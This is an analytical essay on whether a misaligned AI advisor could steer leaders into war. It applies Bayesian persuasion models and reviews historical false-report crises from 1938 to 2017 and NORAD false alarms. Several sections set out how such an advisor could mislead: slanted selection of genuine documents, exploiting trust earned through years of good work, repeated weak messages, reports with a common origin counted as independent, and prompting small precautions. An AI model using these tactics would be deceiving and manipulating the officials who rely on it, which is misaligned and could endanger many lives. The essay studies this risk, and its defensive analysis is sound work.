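
So far, the leader has treated false alarms as honest mistakes. But a misaligned advisor raises them on purpose, and the leader might suspect this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a speaker with a known aim can influence a rational listener.

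"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a biased one. Out of every 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge knows there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite understanding what the prosecutor is doing.

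The prosecutor cannot do better than 60%. A rational listener must expect a message to leave their belief unchanged on average, because anyone who expected their belief to rise should raise it at once. Let *p* be the listener's prior and *t* the threshold of belief at which they act. If the message brings the listener to *t* or above with probability *q*, their average belief afterward is at least *q* × *t*. That average equals *p*, so *q* can be at most *p*/*t*.

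For a leader who would attack first only if the rival's attack were at least as likely as not, *t* is 0.5. A misaligned advisor would then have at most a 40% chance of getting the leader to attack first in the crisis, and at most 0.2% in calm relations. At those maximums, the rival really is about to attack in half of the cases where the leader attacks. If the rival is not planning an attack, the advisor has at most a 25% chance of causing a needless one in the crisis and 0.1% in calm relations.

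Calm lasts longer than crises, though, and whether a rival will attack soon is a new question each month, so the advisor can try repeatedly. If it got its full 0.1% chance every month for ten years, it would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. That is not negligible, but it is still less than half the chance it would have in a single month of crisis.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener can see which investigation the sender chose and that the sender cannot hide or distort the result. An AI advisor that reads thousands of documents and quotes six of them meets neither condition. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that relaxing these assumptions never lets the sender do better, as long as the listener still reasons correctly about what the sender is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) adds that selective quotation can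 be enough to reach the limit. In its model, the sender secretly runs as many studies as it can and reveals only the most favourable result. The listener knows that this may be happening and discounts the result accordingly, yet under fairly general conditions the sender does as well as the prosecutor. Advice made entirely from genuine documents could therefore reach *p*/*t*.

Such advice would be fragile, because at the limit it brings the listener exactly to the threshold. If one independent channel then reported nothing, a belief of 50% would fall to 17%.

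### Listeners who misjudge the advisor

The limit holds only if the listener knows how the advisor behaves. Suppose a leader believes that the advisor raises false alarms in 0.01% of calm months, when in fact it raises one whenever that serves its aim. The leader then gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and one alarm raises the calm belief to 91%. The advisor's chance of success is then close to 1 rather than 0.002.

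Misplaced trust of this kind can be reasonable. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of an advisor's motives and can judge them only by the advisor's conduct. The advisor becomes credible by supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that credibility. Years of good work on other subjects would look the same whether an AI advisor was aligned or waiting for a chance to exploit the trust it had earned.

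The listener's beliefs about the advisor's aims also matter. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds that a listener who overestimates how often their interests coincide is easier to persuade, while one who underestimates it benefits at the advisor's expense. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a listener between trust and distrust, who knows that someone may have tampered with a report but not whether anyone did.

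In the worked example, even a small suspicion of this sort makes an alarm much less persuasive in calm times. If the leader sees a 1% chance that the advisor is misaligned and would raise the alarm whether or not an attack was coming, the likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 100 to about 50, and the leader's belief in an attack reaches 5% instead of 9%. With a 10% suspicion, the ratio is about 9 and the belief stays just under 1%. In a crisis, the same 10% suspicion still leaves the leader 70% sure of an attack. Doubts about AI are therefore a much better defence in calm times than in a crisis, if the leader remembers to apply them, but they also weaken true warnings by the same factor.

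Another assumption is that the sender and listener start with the same prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* that when their priors differ, a sender can often gain from persuasion even where it would gain nothing under a shared prior. The relevant *p* is the leader's own prior, even if it is mistaken. A frightened leader can hold a prior typical of a crisis even when relations are calm, as Yuri Andropov may have done in 1981.

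An advisor might also raise the prior without offering any evidence, by writing the kind of detailed scenario that planning staffs routinely request. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of CIA veteran Richards Heuer's book on the psychology of analysis, observes that constructing such a scenario makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. It reports that CIA analysts usually came away from these exercises taking the unlikely outcome a little more seriously.

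### Many weak messages

People do not follow Bayes' theorem closely. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick describes, volunteers read a series of events and judged how strongly each one pointed to war. When those judgements, combined using Bayes' theorem, gave odds of 19 to 1 for war, the volunteers typically stated odds of 2 to 1. Leaders who under-react like this would change their beliefs even less after a single alarm than the table suggests.

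But repetition can still persuade people who under-react to evidence. Splitting a message into stages doesn't help persuade a rational listener, because a single message could produce the same beliefs. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it can help persuade a listener who under-reacts. They model that listener's new belief as a weighted average of the old belief and the one the evidence warrants. If the old belief gets 60% of the weight, conclusive proof of an attack raises the calm leader's belief to only 40%. Hearing the same proof again raises it to 64%, past the threshold for attack.

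A worse mistake is to count messages with a common origin as independent. Azrieli and Das cite a result by Levy and colleagues that a sender can lead a listener who makes this mistake to any pattern of beliefs. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 and so no stronger than the troop movement, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024, which is enough to take the calm leader past even odds. If all ten restate one slanted reading of the same intercepts, they should count as a single report and leave the leader's belief at 0.2%. The KGB's reporting on RYAN was open to this error, and a single AI advisor that drafts papers for several departments could cause it again without raising any single alarm that anyone would think to check.

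### Small precautions

The threshold of 0.5 was for launching an attack, and leaders do many other things on much weaker beliefs. The rational threshold depends on the stakes. Arieli and Stewart use the example of a buyer who gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 on a bad one, so the buyer should buy only when at least 75% sure that the product is good. For a military precaution, such as recalling crews from leave or dispersing aircraft, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. If the precaution loses 1 when needless and gains 99 when the attack is real, it is worth taking at any probability of attack above 1%.

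With *t* at 0.01, the limit in calm relations rises from 0.002 to 0.1, and the likelihood ratio needed falls from 999 to about 10. The advisor's alarm raised the calm leader's belief to 9%, which was far too low to justify an attack but high enough to justify the precaution. Silence from one independent channel lowered it to 2%, which still justified the precaution, and silence from a second lowered it below 1%. In the crisis, a leader with a prior of 20% would have taken the precaution before receiving any advice. The Soviet air alert of November 1983 may have been such a precaution.

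A precaution can also produce new evidence. Suppose the advisor raises a single alarm, with no forged evidence, and the leader disperses the aircraft while believing an attack is 2% likely. The rival notices and puts its own forces on alert. If the leader's staff think such an alert is ten times as likely from a rival planning an attack as from one that isn't, the leader's belief rises to 17%, close to the 20% prior that stood for a crisis.

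The staff would be making a mistake, because a rival that is only responding to the dispersal would go on alert whether or not it had been planning anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the belief should stay at 2%. Zlotnick warns of a similar confusion over President Kennedy's public statements in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. A mechanical analyst would have counted them as signs that missiles were coming, although Kennedy made them to deter the Soviets from sending any. No formula can determine how often officials avoid this error under pressure.

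Small steps might not lead far. At the limit, 99 out of every 100 precautions would be needless, and officials who kept recalling crews for nothing would soon question the source of the advice. Rivals also get used to each other's exercises and alerts. They may miss a small precaution, or notice it and do nothing, as the Americans did in 1983.

### How much depends on the numbers

Zlotnick advised analysts to repeat their calculations with different figures, and for calm relations the result depends heavily on the prior. The advisor's single alarm raises a leader's prior of 1% to even odds, but it raises a prior of 0.01% only to 1%. Nobody can say with confidence which prior is closer to the truth for, say, Washington's view of Beijing in an ordinary month. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* makes the general point that such probabilities may be fuzzy because they rest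 on little evidence.

Likelihood ratios are no more certain. In September 1969 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing for talks. Fisk records that one of the six CIA analysts thought the visit irrelevant to the chance of war, while another thought it strong evidence against war.

The comparison between crisis and calm still holds, because it depends only on one prior being much lower than the other. The gap between precaution and attack also holds, since a listener who reasons consistently needs much less persuasion to take a minor precaution than to start a war. Whether a precaution would grow into a crisis depends on how leaders set their thresholds for acting, how far they trust a machine's account of a rival, and what the rival does next. The best evidence on those points comes from cases in which a government acted on a false report.

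## Crises that began with a false report

On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. The report was false. Egypt's army began to mobilise the next day, and Egypt and Israel went to war on 5 June. Of the known false reports, this one probably came closest to starting a war between two states that were not already in a confrontation.

Five other episodes between 1938 and 2017 partly resemble this scenario. In each, a government heard something untrue about another state and had to decide what to do before it learned the report was false. Most involved a lie, a forgery or an honest mistake rather than an advisor slanting genuine documents. They are useful mainly as evidence about the later steps: how fast governments act on a false belief, and what happens once somebody corrects it.

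### Egypt and Israel in May 1967

Egypt and Israel were still enemies that planned for war, but a United Nations peacekeeping force had kept their troops apart for more than ten years. Relations between Israel and Syria were much worse. They were quarrelling over who could farm disputed land on their border, and saboteurs were crossing into Israel. On 7 April Israeli fighters had shot down six Syrian jets, according to JTA's *Israel Surprised at Failure of U.N. Head to Blame Syria*. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, so a war on the Syrian border could become Egypt's war too.

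Accounts of the Soviet report put the Israeli force at anywhere from ten to thirteen brigades, according to *The June War* (Parker, 1992). Richard Parker was the political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo in 1967 and later questioned Soviet officials about the affair. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, which draws on Egyptian records and interviews, describes at least three channels through which the report reached Cairo. Soviet officials told Egypt's intelligence service, its foreign ministry, and Anwar Sadat, the speaker of its parliament, who was passing through Moscow. The three warnings came within a day and may have seemed to confirm one another, although all of them came from Moscow.

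The report was also easy to believe because Israeli leaders had been publicly threatening to retaliate against Syria, and Western correspondents in Israel expected an attack sooner or later. Egypt's leaders therefore already thought an attack was likely, and modest evidence was enough to convince them.

On 14 May Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, commander of the Egyptian armed forces, issued a battle order that cited "reliable reports" of huge concentrations of Israeli troops (Jewish Virtual Library, *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*). Egyptian troops passed through Cairo on their way to the Sinai peninsula, which borders Israel. That same day the chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, went to Syria to coordinate plans. He returned on 15 May and told Amer that there was no sign of the Israeli troops, and that the Syrians were not on the alert he would have expected if they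 feared an attack. Fawzi recalled in his memoirs that Amer did not react. Fawzi then began to suspect that the Israeli troops were not Amer's only reason for mobilising, or even the main one.

Egypt carried on, and on 16 May Fawzi sent the commander of the peacekeepers a letter asking him to withdraw his men from their posts on the border, according to the State Department historians' *Editorial Note* on the request. Israel and the United States both denied the Soviet claim. In the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967), U Thant told the Security Council that UN observers had confirmed by 19 May that there were no troop concentrations on either side of the Israeli-Syrian line.

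Parker points out that Egypt could easily have got out of the crisis on 15 or 16 May by claiming that its troops had scared Israel off. Instead it demanded on 18 May that the peacekeepers leave altogether, and five days later it closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Gamal Abdel Nasser knew that Israel would regard the closure as grounds for war. Accounts put his own estimate of the chance of war at the time anywhere from 50% to 100%.

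### Why the inspection changed nothing

One explanation is that the Soviet report was a pretext. Fawzi wrote that Nasser and Amer had both told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any international or regional situation to get rid of the peacekeepers. On 26 May Nasser told trade unionists that he already had authority to act "at the right time", and that the right time came with the threat to Syria. The other explanation is that Nasser and Amer believed the report, responded as they usually did, and then blundered into going further than they had intended because the Arab public cheered their first moves. Nasser told air force officers on 22 May that there had been no plan before 13 May. Parker considers both explanations plausible, and neither Nasser nor Amer left an account that could settle the matter.

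Suppose, using invented numbers, that Egypt's leaders were 80% sure of the Soviet report on 14 May, and that an inspector would fail to find ten brigades one time in ten. Fawzi's visit should then have reduced their belief to about 29%. If the UN observers were equally reliable and independent of him, their finding should have reduced it to about 4%. Unless Egypt's leaders gave almost no weight to either source, belief in the brigades cannot explain why they closed the strait. They might still have believed that Israel *intended* to attack Syria, since Israel's threats were real and it could call up reserves quickly. Fawzi could not have ruled out such a plan by looking for brigades. An AI advisor that made claims only about a rival's intentions would be similarly hard to refute by inspection.

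Egypt's precautionary first moves also removed a safeguard. U Thant reported that once Egyptian troops advanced to the border, the peacekeepers could no longer act as a buffer, and that their withdrawal had become almost inevitable even before he received a formal request for it. By 19 May observers could see troops moving on both sides of the Egyptian-Israeli border. The false report hardly mattered by then, because the confrontation had become real and each side had reason to worry.

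Parker thinks the disastrous error was about Egypt's own army. In December 1966 the army's director of plans and operations had reported that it would not be ready to fight Israel while a third of its forces were in Yemen for the civil war there. American and Israeli intelligence agreed. Amer received the report and apparently did nothing. Five months later he and Nasser were confident enough to risk a war, which they lost in six days. Most discussion of AI and war concerns false claims about the enemy, but flattering assessments of a government's own strength could be equally dangerous, and leaders have less reason to suspect them.

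### The Soviet Union loses control

Historians still disagree about why Moscow sent the report. In 1990 Soviet officials told Parker that nobody had invented it. By their account, it was already in their intelligence system and nobody had evaluated it properly. Senior people believed it because it matched their view of Israel, and they passed it to Egypt as a friendly gesture. A secret speech that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave two weeks after the war began suggests the decision was more calculated. Bar-Noi, in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, analyses a Polish copy of the speech and concludes that Moscow wanted Egypt to move troops to Israel's border so that Israel, facing a war on two fronts, would leave Syria alone. However, Bar-Noi also finds the speech apologetic, and it does not explain where the information about Israeli troops came from. Egyptian records of what Soviet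 leaders said during the crisis are hard to reconcile with some historians' view that the Soviet Union wanted a war.

An Egyptian delegation visited Moscow from 25 to 28 May, after Nasser had closed the strait without consulting his allies. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Egyptians that they had already won politically and militarily, and asked what more they wanted. Elbahtimy recounts that the diplomat Vladimir Semyonov took one of them aside and pleaded with him not to start a war. The Soviet government had passed on the false report, and it spent part of the following weeks trying to contain the effects. It failed, even though it was Egypt's main arms supplier.

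A misaligned advisor would face the same difficulty if it wanted a particular outcome, such as a short crisis that its own side won. The difficulty would be much smaller for an advisor that just wanted a war.

On 10 June, with Israeli tanks advancing towards Damascus, Moscow sent warships towards the Syrian coast and warned President Lyndon Johnson that it would act, with military force if necessary, unless Israel stopped within hours. Johnson's government pressed Israel to stop, and Israel ended its offensive that evening. None of the six cases came closer to involving nuclear forces, but several governments had made many choices in the four weeks since the false report, and Moscow made its threat in response to a real war.

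### The German troops of May 1938

An earlier false report, in May 1938, also caused a mobilisation within about a day, and its worst effects came after people stopped believing it. Relations between Germany and Czechoslovakia were already tense. Germany had annexed Austria in March and was encouraging unrest in the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia. On 19 May reports came in, mostly from Czechoslovak sources, that German troops were gathering near the border, and the Czechoslovak government ordered a partial mobilisation the next day. Krämer (2014), in *Hitlers Kriegskurs, Appeasement und die „Maikrise“ 1938*, describes 48 hours of panic in which war seemed imminent, and calls the episode one of the great remaining puzzles in the history of the war's origins.

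The British ambassador protested in Berlin. Time's *Second Sarajevo* reported that German officials told him any troop movements were normal transfers from winter to summer quarters. Nobody found an invasion force, and the alarm soon subsided.

Within days of the May 1938 scare, German newspapers were saying that Britain and France had manufactured the crisis to prevent something Germany had never contemplated, according to a dispatch in Papers Past's *Czech Crisis*. On 28 May Adolf Hitler instructed his advisers to prepare an attack on Czechoslovakia, and two days later he declared his unalterable decision to destroy it, according to the popular history page LovecPokladu.cz's *18.5. 1938 German troops appeared at the border*. He had been planning against Czechoslovakia before the scare, so it probably hardened or hastened his decision rather than causing it. The correction reassured only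 the people who had believed the report, and Hitler still resented the accusation and the impression that he had backed down.

### Brasstacks, a crisis without a deceiver

India and Pakistan nearly went to war between November 1986 and March 1987, though nobody had tried to mislead either country. Relations between the two rivals were quiet when India began Operation Brasstacks, its largest military exercise up to then, in the desert near the Pakistani border. The exercise involved sixteen divisions, three of them armoured. Pakistan thought it might be preparation for an invasion and moved its own forces.

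In this case, Indian intelligence mistakenly placed a single Pakistani armoured division at a threatening point close to the border. The division had either left its garrison or failed to return on time, but it was further back, guarding routes that an Indian invasion might take. Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India office, recalls in ADST's *Brass Tacks* (2017), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, that each side was reacting to the other's reaction, which reminded officials of 1914.

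The tension peaked around 23 January, about two months after the Brasstacks exercise began, when the two governments agreed to talk and reopened a hotline between their military headquarters. On 28 January the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb and might use it. India probably learned of this almost at once and dismissed it, according to Chari's *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia* (2013). Chari and colleagues had earlier concluded that the real worry was a large conventional war starting through accident or misperception. Neither country had a nuclear force ready to use, so the crisis was not a nuclear one.

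American officials helped by correcting the error. They could see from satellites where the division was. They told the Indians that it was not where India thought, but did not give its location or show anyone photographs. Robert Oakley, then on the National Security Council staff, says that Washington checked the alarming reports that reached both governments and usually found the situation much less dire. Smith adds that participants at a later conference confirmed that the information had helped. Diplomats have some reason to remember their own work as useful, but the account makes sense because the Americans had a source independent of both countries' intelligence services and both governments wanted a way out of the crisis. President Zia ul-Haq of Pakistan and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India found a public one by meeting at a cricket match. On 2 March their negotiators agreed to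 pull the troops back.

### The telephone call of November 2008

On 26 November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai, and India suspected a group based in Pakistan. Two nights later a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Zardari's staff had skipped their usual procedure of taking a message, consulting the foreign ministry and calling back. By the next morning fighter jets were patrolling over Pakistan's capital with live ammunition. A security official raised the possibility of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

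The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he told her he had not spoken to Zardari. The alarm had largely passed by Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the call. One Pakistani official defended the alert by saying that war might not have been imminent but nobody could take chances, and this reasoning makes small precautions easy to provoke.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, who was in a Pakistani jail over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl and had a smuggled mobile phone. They said he had first rung Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari. The Indian operator started to verify the call and told him the minister would get back to him. Similar checks kept him from reaching Rice. The investigators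 also said he had got through to Pakistan's army chief, which the army's spokesman found unbelievable.

The crisis calmed quickly, but the truth took longer to establish. More than a week later, Pakistan's information minister was still insisting that the call had come from a verified Indian ministry number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). According to leaked cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee really had made the call. India's national security adviser contradicted her that day, and she changed her account on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected that she had misunderstood talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari phoned. She had no connection with the hoaxer, yet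 she supported his lie for two days. A second source can be independent of a deceiver and still confirm a false report by mistake, especially in a crisis, when officials prepare many contingency plans that can be misread.

### Catalytic nuclear war

If the investigators were right, Sheikh was trying to get two nuclear-armed states to fight each other. Strategists use the term "catalytic nuclear war" for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two others. None has ever happened, but the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

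James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that new technology makes it more plausible for a third party to provoke a nuclear crisis between two states. He says the third party no longer needs nuclear weapons of its own, because it can manipulate the information on which nuclear decisions depend. AI makes convincing fakes and some cyberattacks cheaper, so less capable groups can attempt them. Leaders and officers who are short of time and overloaded with data rely more on intuition, and may also trust automated systems too much to notice their errors. Cyberattacks are also hard to trace, so each side may blame the other. Johnson calls an operation designed to make this happen "double-sided", and Sheikh's calls to both governments were a primitive example.

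The argument is stronger for exploiting a crisis than for creating one. Of Johnson's fictional scenarios, one takes place during heightened tension, and his explanation of another relies on leaders in a crisis assuming the worst. A third could begin in a quiet rivalry between two nuclear-armed states. An outside state hires hackers to leak a fake video into one rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. The video shows the other rival's commanders planning a first strike, and the state that receives it attacks. This scenario assumes that a government would go to war over one video without checking with anyone else. In the earlier worked example, one alarm left the calm leader only 9% sure of an attack. Johnson acknowledges that officials might uncover a fake in time, or that the accused state might privately reassure its rival.

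His scenarios also depend on forgery or hacking, and an AI advisor limited to genuine material could do neither. But it would have an advantage over an outside group, because it would already be inside the government and its users would expect to hear from it, whereas Sheikh had to get past an operator.

### A minister and a fake news story

Johnson's first case, from December 2016, is the only one of the six that involved two nuclear-armed states with no confrontation between them. Pakistan and Israel had no diplomatic relations, but they also had no common border or direct territorial dispute. On 20 December, a website called AWD News published a story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that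 "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", as Geo News (2016) reported.

The fake report was a poor one, as it attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had resigned as defence minister in May, according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel*. On 24 December, Israel's defence ministry replied to Asif on Twitter that Ya'alon had never said it and that the reports were "entirely false". The dispute ended there, and neither country is known to have moved any forces.

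A senior official of a nuclear power believed a very improbable claim on very weak evidence, so a low prior seems to offer less protection than Bayes' theorem suggests. But he responded with a tweet, which took almost no effort, whereas ordering an alert would have meant persuading generals who had their own sources. Israel had no reason to treat a minister's tweet as preparation for an attack and good reason to correct him. Measured against the five conditions for a nuclear crisis, the story led to a belief, a visible act and an answer within four days, but the answer calmed the situation.

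### The Qatar blockade

Early on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks by the country's emir calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas. The emir had not made them. Qatar issued a denial in 45 minutes, compared with the four days Israel took to deny the fake story, but Saudi state media kept broadcasting the remarks. Despite the denial, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar on 5 June, and its Gulf neighbours closed their borders to it.

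American intelligence officials concluded that the UAE had arranged the hack of Qatari government sites and that senior Emirati officials had discussed it the day before, according to Washington Post reporting reprinted in The Independent (*UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*). The UAE's foreign affairs minister rejected the claim (DW, *UAE denies Qatar media hack*, 2017).

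The Gulf states had long feuded over Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood, its television network Al Jazeera and its ties with Iran. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors for eight months in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qatar and its Neighbors*. Relations appeared good just before the crisis, when President Trump met the Gulf leaders in Riyadh and declared them unified. The boycotting states' thirteen demands included closing Al Jazeera and expelling people they regarded as terrorists. Those grievances were years old and would have existed whether or not the emir had said anything about Iran.

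The planted remarks probably did not change what the boycotting governments believed about Qatar. They gave at least some of those governments an occasion to do something they already wanted to do, and if the American officials were right, the UAE knew that the remarks were false. None of the states had nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether war was ever close. The Express Tribune reported that Kuwait's emir said in September that "we have stopped any military action", but it also noted that both sides had ruled out force. The boycotting states rejected some of what the emir said.

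### Comparing the cases

| Case | Relations beforehand | False or mistaken report | First correction | Time from report to mobilisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Open dispute, already tense | German troops massing at the border | Within days | About 1 day | No fighting; Hitler more hostile |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Quiet rivalry, but Israel and Syria were clashing | Israeli brigades massing against Syria | 2 days | 1 day | War after 23 days |
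| India and Pakistan, 1986–87 | Quiet rivalry | Exercise taken for an invasion; division in the wrong place | During the build-up | About 2 months from the start of the exercise to the peak | Both sides withdrew |
| India and Pakistan, 2008 | Crisis | Threat by telephone | Within hours | Less than 1 day (air alert) | Calm after about 24 hours |
| Pakistan and Israel, 2016 | Calm, without diplomatic relations | Israeli nuclear threat | 4 days | None; a nuclear warning on Twitter after 3 days | Nothing further |
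| Qatar and its neighbours, 2017 | Partners with an old feud | Remarks by Qatar's emir | 45 minutes | None; blockade after 12 days | Years of boycott, no fighting |

In three of the four cases where forces moved, they moved within about a day of the report, while checking took longer or had hardly begun. Fawzi left for Syria to check the report on the day the Egyptian army started to mobilise. This suggests that an independent channel can prevent the first precaution only if it is already working when the false report arrives.

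The speed of a correction explains little about whether it worked. The fastest one, in Qatar in 2017, failed completely, while American assurances during the 1987 Brasstacks crisis helped even though both armies were already at the border. Corrections worked in 1987, 2008 and 2016, when both governments wanted the matter to end. They failed in 2017 and probably in 1967 because someone in power had other reasons for a confrontation. A crisis can therefore continue after the false report that started it is exposed, but the evidence for this comes mostly from cases where the report suited leaders.

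That makes it harder to say how much the report mattered. A false report can easily give a pretext to a leader who is looking for one, but such a leader might have found another. Egypt might have used the next clash on the Syrian border to expel the peacekeepers. In that case, the Soviet report affected the timing of the crisis more than its likelihood, although a later crisis, with fewer Egyptian troops in Yemen, might have led to a war that went differently or to no war at all.

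None of the six cases shows a false report turning friendly states into enemies or calm relations into a nuclear crisis. Neither this nor the movement of forces in four of the six supports a strong conclusion, because these cases are well known for the dramatic events that followed. False reports that officials ignored left few traces, and historians have had little reason to look for them.

In May 1966, a year before the war, Soviet newspapers were already saying that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. One said that about a third of the Israeli army had gone there straight from a parade in Haifa. On 25 May Semyonov, who would later plead with the Egyptians for restraint, delivered an official protest to Israel's ambassador. These details come from a research article reposted by the Israeli media-monitoring service IMRA. Egypt did not mobilise and no war followed. The Soviet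 government made much the same claim in both years, so a study of 1967 alone would wrongly suggest that the claim was enough to start a war.

If governments received a thousand alarming false reports over these eight decades and four led them to move forces, the rate would be 0.4%, not the two-thirds one would infer from the table. Nobody knows how many such reports there were. The table could also be missing false reports that did lead governments to move forces, because historians would record an undetected deception as a genuine threat. It also favours sudden reports that have a date, and leaves out slow build-ups of slanted assessments, like the claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002–03, because no single day marks when the false belief began.

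The table contains one case involving nuclear-armed states in calm relations, and it ended harmlessly. By the earlier rule of thumb for error-free trials, one harmless case is too few to set an upper limit on how often such cases would end in harm.

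## A false warning of attack in calm times

Historians cannot count the false reports that governments ignored, but American officers kept a tally of some of theirs for a few years. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 147 emergency conferences about possible missile threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980. None of the threats was an attack, and officers called the next level of conference only four times.

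These records help in judging the sudden route to a nuclear crisis, in which an AI advisor falsely claims that an attack is imminent or under way. Warning of an imminent attack is called strategic warning. It draws on signs that build up over days or weeks, such as troop movements or submarines leaving port. Analysts produce it by interpreting evidence, as the KGB's officers did for RYAN. Warning of an attack already under way is called tactical warning, and it comes mostly from instruments that detect missiles in flight. Nobody has long to study it, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less.

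### How officers confirm a missile warning

American missile warning relies on satellites, which detect the infrared light of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars, which track the missile itself some minutes later. Either can give a false alarm on its own, but hardly anything except a missile would set off both. Sunlight reflecting off clouds can produce a signal like a rocket's, and in 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

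In 1980 four command posts monitored warning data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three, so their duty officers could compare its analysis with some of the raw data.

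An ambiguous signal led to a missile display conference, a call among duty officers. If the threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had called one.

Officers also had to judge whether an attack made political sense, and NORAD built that judgement into its rules. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two of these justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times the strategic intelligence was negative,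 so both satellites and radars had to show signs of attack. In a crisis the intelligence might already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. These are Cold War rules, and the current ones are not public.

### Five false alarms

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began inside NORAD's own computers, when a simulated Soviet attack, often described as a training tape, got into the live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed within a minute that the picture did not fit a real attack and judged it false in less than six. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars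 were working normally and had detected none. No nuclear bombers moved, but ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, and his account is hard to reconcile with documents that the National Security Archive has published since then. They indicate that eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

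On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. A faulty computer chip costing less than 50 cents was replacing zeros with 2s in a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. Within about two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the command takes this step even when it knows the data are ambiguous. The Pentagon's display later showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

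According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the night almost minute by minute and finds no good reason why the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. That conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

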